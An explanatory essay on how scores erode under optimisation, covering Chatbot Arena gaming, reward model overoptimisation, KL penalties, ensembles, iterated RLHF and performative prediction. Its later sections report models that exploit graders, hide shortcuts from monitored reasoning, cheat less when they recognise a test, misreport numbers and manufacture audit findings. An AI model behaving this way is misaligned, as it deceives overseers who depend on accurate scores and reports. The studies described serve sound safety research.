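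Another complaint was that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation exaggerates the problem by using so few models with such different strengths. Any loss of accuracy from retiring models is also not erosion, because it isn't caused by entrants adapting.

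### Llama 4 in April 2025

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version came second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the Arena version.

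Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions.

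Arena added the released version to the ranking, where it placed below models that were months old. According to AiNews, these included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the released version did respectably on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, ranking 15th of 101 models at launch.

People mistook the experimental model's rating for a score of the released model, which a rule requiring the tested and released versions to match can prevent. The rating may also have overstated how useful the experimental model was, and the rule would not have helped with that if Meta had released that version.

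### How length, formatting and tone win votes

In August 2024, eight months before the Llama 4 episode, the operators measured how much style affects votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The calculation then estimates each feature's effect on votes and removes it from the ratings.

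Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an answer longer than its rival by that amount wins about 56 per cent of votes between otherwise equal models. That advantage is worth about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026. A difference of one standard deviation in lists is worth about 5 points.

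The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. LMSYS warned that length can also correlate with quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The adjustment may therefore penalise some answers whose extra length made them better.

For a later study, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. After Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. These results are also observational, so positive answers may have won because better models happen to write more positive answers.

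The evidence about flattery is weaker, because the "very positive" category covers enthusiasm and encouragement, which need not involve praising the user. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader complained that nearly all the experimental Llama 4's answers opened with something like "That's a very insightful question!", but this is only one person's impression.

Arena began the tone study because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Companies may have turned to emoji and enthusiasm after Arena started adjusting for length and lists, in which case they were adapting to the revised score. But they may also have made their models friendlier because customers liked it, and nobody has published a test that separates the two explanations.

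### The rules and the ranking in 2026

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither, and according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants. Arena did tighten the rule whose weakness Llama 4 had exposed. A company that wants a rating before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the released one is different.

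Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Limits very common prompts, removes votes where the user tried to find out a model's name, and gives more weight to rarely shown models |
| September 2025 | Removes votes from people with abnormal voting patterns |
| September 2025 | Marks ratings from private tests as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
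| May 2026 | Corrects for a preference for the left-hand answer in a new kind of comparison |

The "preliminary" label goes further than Arena's first promise, which covered only companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label warns readers that luck may have affected a model's launch score, but they still cannot see how many variants the company tried. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models.

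Constantin reports that by June 2026 Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Arena therefore ranks models made by some of its own customers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, although its evaluations would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting the ranking.

The top models have similar ratings. On 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4, according to 凤凰网. By 23 November, three Gemini 4 models held the top three places, with 1527, 1520 and 1513 points. The new leader would beat a model with the September leader's rating in only about 53 per cent of votes.

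Claude Fable 5.2 entered the November ranking in 7th place with 1503 points, the same rating as Opus 4.6, which had joined in February. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Fable 5.2 scored far higher than the leading models of early 2026. The tie looks much like saturation, even though Arena's ratings have no maximum. Many visitors probably ask questions that both models answer well, and some may not be able to tell which answer to a harder question is right. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking based on the most expert 5.5 per cent of prompts, which it said separated models more sharply.

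In June 2026 Arena also launched Agent Arena, which tracks how models do on longer tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files. One of its scores measured how well a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances to do well. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September. There is no sign that any company had exploited the flaw.

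## Training a language model against a fixed reward model

Companies take months to learn what Arena's voters like, but a language model can adapt to a score much faster, within a single training run. Developers use comparisons like Arena's to build a reward model, then train the language model to score well on it.

### The training loop

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps for building a reward model. A developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. The language model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model that scores any answer. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. The labels are noisy,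 because people typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs.

The developer then freezes the reward model and starts a loop. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Coste and colleagues repeated this loop 3,000 times.

Each training step is like a round of a contest in which the language model competes. Training can produce exploits without any planning. If long answers score slightly higher, the next update makes them more common, and later batches contain even longer ones. Because the reward model never changes, a flaw that raises the score at step 100 will usually still raise it at step 3,000.

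If a language model's score stops tracking the goal while it trains against a fixed reward model, competition is not the cause, because the model has no rivals. Its score doesn't depend on what anyone else submits, it can't copy another team's exploit, and there is no first-place prize that makes risky strategies worthwhile.

Developers can also use a frozen reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, they generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The language model does not adapt to the reward model, so comparing this method with reinforcement learning helps to separate the effects of selection from those of adaptation.

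### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, but paying people to judge them all would have cost too much. Instead, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer.

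The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large model to check the results. Both models' scores rose at first, but later the large model's score, called the gold reward, fell while the small model's score kept rising. This divergence is called overoptimisation.

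The researchers measured how far the language model had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of answers:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n it was

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. A higher α means a larger gain from optimisation, and a higher β means an earlier and steeper decline. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

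The gold reward peaks where the slope of the formula is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β*d*.

If α is 0.7 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at *d* = 1.75, or about 57 answers per prompt. The table also shows the reward model's own score, assuming its scores for the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

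| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Reward model's score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 57 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 0.21 |

In this example, ten answers give 90 per cent of the largest possible gain. A developer who saw only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop at 57 answers, because the score is still rising at 60,000.

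Reinforcement learning loses its gains more gradually than best-of-n sampling. If *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, doubles from its value at the peak, the best-of-n formula gives no gain, while the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61 per cent of the peak gain, whatever the coefficients. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore lose about 39 per cent of its peak gain by step 2,000.

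This does not make reinforcement learning safer per unit of score. It uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Why the gold reward falls

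The earlier model assumed that quality and exploit were independent and normally distributed. Under those assumptions, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall, so at least one assumption is wrong here.

Gao and colleagues think that extremal failures cause most overoptimisation. Optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores are less reliable for such answers. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, but beyond some length they stop improving. Selection alone can cause this, since best-of-n sampling overoptimises without changing the language model.

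The gold reward is a stand-in for human judgement. The experiment used noiseless labels and left out the mistakes people make when they compare answers, such as preferring one that only looks correct. The formulas describe how a small reward model departs from a larger one, and the departure from what people want could be greater.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

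### How size and data move the peak

With a larger reward model, the peak comes later and is higher. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the best-of-n example, if α stayed at 0.7 and β fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak would move from 57 answers to about 630, and the gain at the peak would rise from 0.61 to 0.82.

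More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same for both. This is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by 2026 standards.

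In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and worked out how the peak depends on data. Their gold reward came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

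Their theory treats the quality of answers as random draws from a normal curve. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

√(min(ln *M*, *K*)),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. While *K* is the smaller quantity, moving further from the starting model can help. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse.

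The best observed gains closely followed the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. Ln *M* without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln *M*, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent.

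By the same rule, doubling the comparisons justifies at most 0.7 nats more divergence. Developers can't apply that number directly to reinforcement learning, which uses much more divergence for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues also tested a method that reweights existing answers to approximate reinforcement learning, and got similar results. But they did not train a language model against their reward models or run a test with human preferences, and they leave both to future work.

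### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the language model for moving too far. From each answer's score they subtract

penalty weight × ln(current probability / starting probability),

where the probabilities are those of the model giving that answer. With a weight of 0.01, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.046 points. With a weight of 0.2 it loses 0.92.

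In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but at any distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have heavy tails, a model can reach any average score, however high, while staying as close as desired to its starting point. It does this by giving its usual answers almost all the time and, very rarely, an answer with a huge score.

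To raise its average score by about 1 in this way, a developer's model can answer one prompt in 100 with a response that the reward model overrates by 100 points, or one in 10,000 with a response overrated by 10,000 points. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were at the start. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³, with a normal curve.

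| Size of the error | How often the model exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 5,000 nats |

If the distribution has a heavy tail, a larger exploit incurs a smaller penalty, so the penalty steers the model towards it. At least 99 per cent of the answers are no better than before training. If the distribution is normal, the extreme answers were so improbable before training that the penalty rules them out.

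Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of it. The scores from two open reward models they tested were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A language model that used the best such string in 1 per cent of its answers would move 13.35 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

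Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation in experiments like Gao's. A likelier reason is that errors depend on the kind of answer, which breaks the assumption of independence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems not to hold in practice. Their proof also shows only that disastrous solutions exist, and training may not find them. But the theorem is a good reason to cap any score that can occasionally be enormous, such as points in a game.

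### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can compare their scores to spot an exploit. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models, called ensembles. All five models in a group used the same comparisons but started from different random settings and received the data in a different order.

They combined the reward models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four reward models score an answer at about 0.9 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 3. The average is about 1.32, so this answer would beat a sound one that all five score at 1.2. The lowest score is below 1, and so is the average minus half the variance, so the sound answer would win under either of those methods.

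Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers showed no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the penalty for disagreement, but it did when they used the plain average. With the mislabelled data, the lowest score and the penalty gave a final gold reward up to about 75 per cent higher than a single reward model did.

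In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement. The ensemble let the language model move further before its answers got worse.

This protection is limited because the five reward models shared their training data and came from the same pretrained model. If all of them overrate long answers, they will all score a long, empty one too highly, and none of the three rules will reject it. The training runs were also short by current standards.

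### Models that learn what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model, and warned that the formulas might break down for models that were. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that its developers had kept out of this training, so its skill was more general than a set of memorised tricks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open copy of the model for other researchers to study.

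Ordinary training can push a model in a similar direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. It examined whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it believed the grader (the automatic process that scores its work) would reward. The two usually coincide, so good behaviour alone can't show which one the model is following.

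They therefore trained two copies of each version on invented articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The model was then tested on a task it could not finish without a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

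| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference in the last column the grader gap. The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because a capable model might disbelieve them in a prompt or recognise them as a test. The gap tended to grow during training when the conflict was over trivial matters of coding style. It changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

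To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding-style question, the gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to.

The evidence about ordinary training is narrower, since it comes from one run of an older model, and the trend varied between tests. In the earlier version, reading either set of documents also made the model break fewer promises, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked.

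Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards, because doing so helps in many tasks, while a narrow trick helps in only a few. They also warn that more varied training, the usual remedy for narrow tricks, may not help. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training cannot penalise it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework that could help test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

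### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it to catch cheating, using what a model writes about shortcuts as a proxy metric for the shortcuts it takes. Google accidentally tested how training pressure affects this metric.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

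Words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the decline, though this comparison rests on only two runs. The reasoning remained useful because it still mentioned most of the shortcuts at the end, but counting mentions would have suggested that the model was cheating less when it was probably cheating more.

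### Cheating rates in current models

The newest models differ greatly in how often they exploit a flawed score. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios where they could score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent. The figure was 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training against a score therefore does not always lead to cheating at these higher rates.

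The rates may be low partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an independent researcher gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

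The researcher spent only a couple of days on this work and called it very tentative. The result comes from a single task, so it can't show how much recognition of tests lowered the Gray Swan figures. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and in other tests it misreported the numbers its code used.

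## Retraining the reward model between rounds

A frozen reward model makes most of its mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on, so developers often pause training partway and have people compare the language model's latest answers. They train a new reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model against it. If the old reward model overrated long, empty answers, the new comparisons will contain many of them, people will rank them lower, and the new reward model should score them lower too.

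Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) retrains the reward model between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues with using it first, in 2022. Reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers because their training data contained few of them, and new rounds supplied more. But the language model can adapt to each new reward model, much as entrants adapted to each new pay rule at Numerai. Retraining might therefore stop overoptimisation, delay it, or replace one exploit with another.

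### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested this on a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled all the comparisons in place of people. The reward models trained on those labels had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a fresh reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds and repeated every version of the experiment eight times with different random seeds, except for one version that they repeated four times.

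The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001. It subtracted only 0.02 points at a divergence of 200 nats, so it barely constrained the model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round began from the original language model.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: all the comparisons so far, only the newest 1,000, or 1,000 sampled from across all rounds. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round that meant 4,000 comparisons, so part of the advantage probably came from having more data. In a different setup, Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

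The amount of data can't explain all of the improvement, because the version that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse. That version had no more data than the first round, but its data covered more recent answers. This is the study's best evidence that retraining works for the reason developers expect. Sampling from every round did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons, which suggests that old data help mainly by adding to the total. The study has no single-round run with 4,000 comparisons, so it doesn't show how much better four rounds are than one large first batch.

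Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The average scores did not show all of it. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores and found that the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the answers it rates highest, which training makes more common.

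A developer could also keep the old reward models and combine them with the new one. For reward models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights worked no better than using the newest model alone. For those with 160 million, taking the average or lowest score worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data, but this requires every old model to score every answer.

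### Restarting or continuing

Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's trained language model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When they restarted from the original model, with comparisons chosen in the same way, results improved every round. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its trained model also gave steady improvement, more so with the larger reward model, but results stayed below those from restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

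A model that has spent a round exploiting a flaw in the reward model produces less varied answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model still gives, so if good ones have almost disappeared, even an accurate new reward model can do little to bring them back. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it measures distance from the model at the start of the current round, which is already damaged.

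Restarting the model each round discards both the exploit and whatever the model had really learned, but keeps the comparisons that exposed the exploit. Four rounds take 24,000 training steps, but the final model has had only 6,000 of them and can move no further from its starting point than one round allows. Wolf and colleagues suspect that starting partway could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

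### When retraining settles down

Wolf and colleagues note that their loop is a case of a more general problem, in which using a model changes the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that result when the model is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that would have done best on the latest data:

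θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on *D*(θ_t).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the settings or the data change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

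Their biased coin example can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers and at first predicts a 50 per cent default rate for both. At that prediction, 70 per cent of the risky group and 30 per cent of the safe group default. Each point the bank then adds to its prediction for the risky group raises that group's actual rate by 0.2 points, and each point it subtracts for the safe group lowers that group's rate by 0.2 points.

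| Stage | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| After two | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| After three | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Smallest possible error | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

At the stable point, the bank's prediction matches the defaults it helps to cause. But the bank would make smaller errors by predicting 83.3 per cent, because the higher interest rate would push more risky borrowers into default and make their outcomes easier to predict. Prediction error is therefore a poor proxy metric if the goal is for borrowers to repay.

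Retraining may never settle if people react too sharply. Suppose drivers all avoid a road whenever an app gives at least a 50 per cent chance of a jam, and all take it otherwise. If the app gives a 100 per cent chance, the road is clear. After retraining on that day, the app gives a 0 per cent chance, so everyone takes the road and it jams. The app is wrong every day, with a squared error of 1, although a constant prediction of 50 per cent would cut the error to 0.25.

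Pooling old data can dampen such swings. If the app averaged all past days, its predictions would run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining methods converge on a broader class of problems when they also use data from earlier rounds. This damping may have helped Wolf's pooled reward models, although the weak results from sampling across rounds suggest that it mattered less than the amount of data.

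*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that repeated retraining can converge to the worst possible result. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*, where *z* describes the population, and the population responds to the model by moving to *z* = 0.75θ. For any fixed *z*, the loss is lowest at θ = *z*, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and θ shrinks towards zero. But once the population has responded, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Each retraining therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises the loss after the population responds.

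In examples of this kind, it happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so the convergence condition doesn't rule it out. Perdomo and colleagues prove, under an extra condition on the loss, that every stable point is close to the best point when the data react weakly. But their bound on the gap grows in proportion to ε, so it guarantees little when the reaction is strong.

### Entrants who pay to change their features

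Hardt and colleagues studied a version of this problem in 2016 under the name strategic classification. An institution announces a rule for sorting people, and each person can spend money or effort to change their features before the institution applies it. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of their theory and simulate it with loan applicants, using credit data from Kaggle.

In the simulation, changing a feature by an amount Δ costs Δ²/(2ε), so the best change is ε times the feature's weight in the bank's rule. If each open credit line adds 0.5 to an applicant's risk score and ε is 2, the applicant closes one line, which costs 0.25 and lowers the score by 0.5. The applicant's chance of default stays the same, so the whole improvement is an exploit. The easier it is to change features, the larger ε is and the harder it is to guarantee that retraining will settle. The ranking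 of applicants doesn't change, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest model, because every applicant faces the same costs.

In iterated RLHF, the reward model plays the role of the bank and the language model that of the applicant. If a reward model were stable, a developer could train a language model against it, retrain the reward model on the results and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues explain that the theorem does not guarantee this because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different language model after training, so ε may have no useful upper bound. The loss of a neural network also generally lacks the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining may still converge without all three conditions, but convergence is not guaranteed.

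The theory also requires a given reward model to produce the same data whenever it is in use. Restarting the language model's training each round roughly meets this requirement, since the language model's answers depend mainly on the current reward model. Continuing training from the previous round does not meet it, because the answers also depend on every earlier reward model.

### Human judges and larger models

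Retraining probably works less well with human judges than it did with Wolf's simulated one. The gold model applied the same standard in all four rounds, never tired, and could not be wrong, because its score defined quality. If a language model learns to write answers that only look correct, people will often choose them in the next set of comparisons, and a reward model retrained on those choices will score them highly too. Retraining can bring the reward model closer to its judges without correcting their mistakes.

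The models were also very small by current standards. More capable models may find exploits that a model with 410 million parameters would not, although Gao and colleagues saw no such effect between the two model sizes they tested.

Rosu and Wang's *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, although they redesigned the reward by hand instead of retraining it. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded worrying findings, Haiku learned to manufacture them. They then hid a known behaviour in each target and scored the investigation as a success or failure, and Haiku learned to state conclusions it had not established.

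Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, though they also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality in the best version, ahead of the more capable Opus 4.6 at 68.0. Both failures came from what the reward measured, so more data of the same kind might not have fixed them. Rosu and Wang could change the task, but a developer who only retrains the reward model relies on the new comparisons to expose a flaw.

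### Traits that spread without a reward

New comparisons also do little about habits that judges neither like nor dislike. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how such habits can spread. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. For any trait that is visible in the answers themselves, one step changes its average level by exactly

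cov(ω, *s*).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers flatter the user, and 30 of these are correct, compared with 20 of the other 50. If a training step rewards only correctness, multiplying the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.9, the share of flattering answers still rises from 50 to 51 per cent (30 × 1.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 51).

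Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Over 100 updates, the equation closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. Since the equation follows from the definitions, the close match mainly shows that developers can estimate it from samples. The equation also requires each answer's probability after the update, so developers can't use it as a warning before they train.

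If a developer continues from the same language model, such a trait can build up over several rounds. Restarting removes the trait from the language model, but the new reward model may still learn from the comparisons to favour it if it often appears in the answers people prefer.

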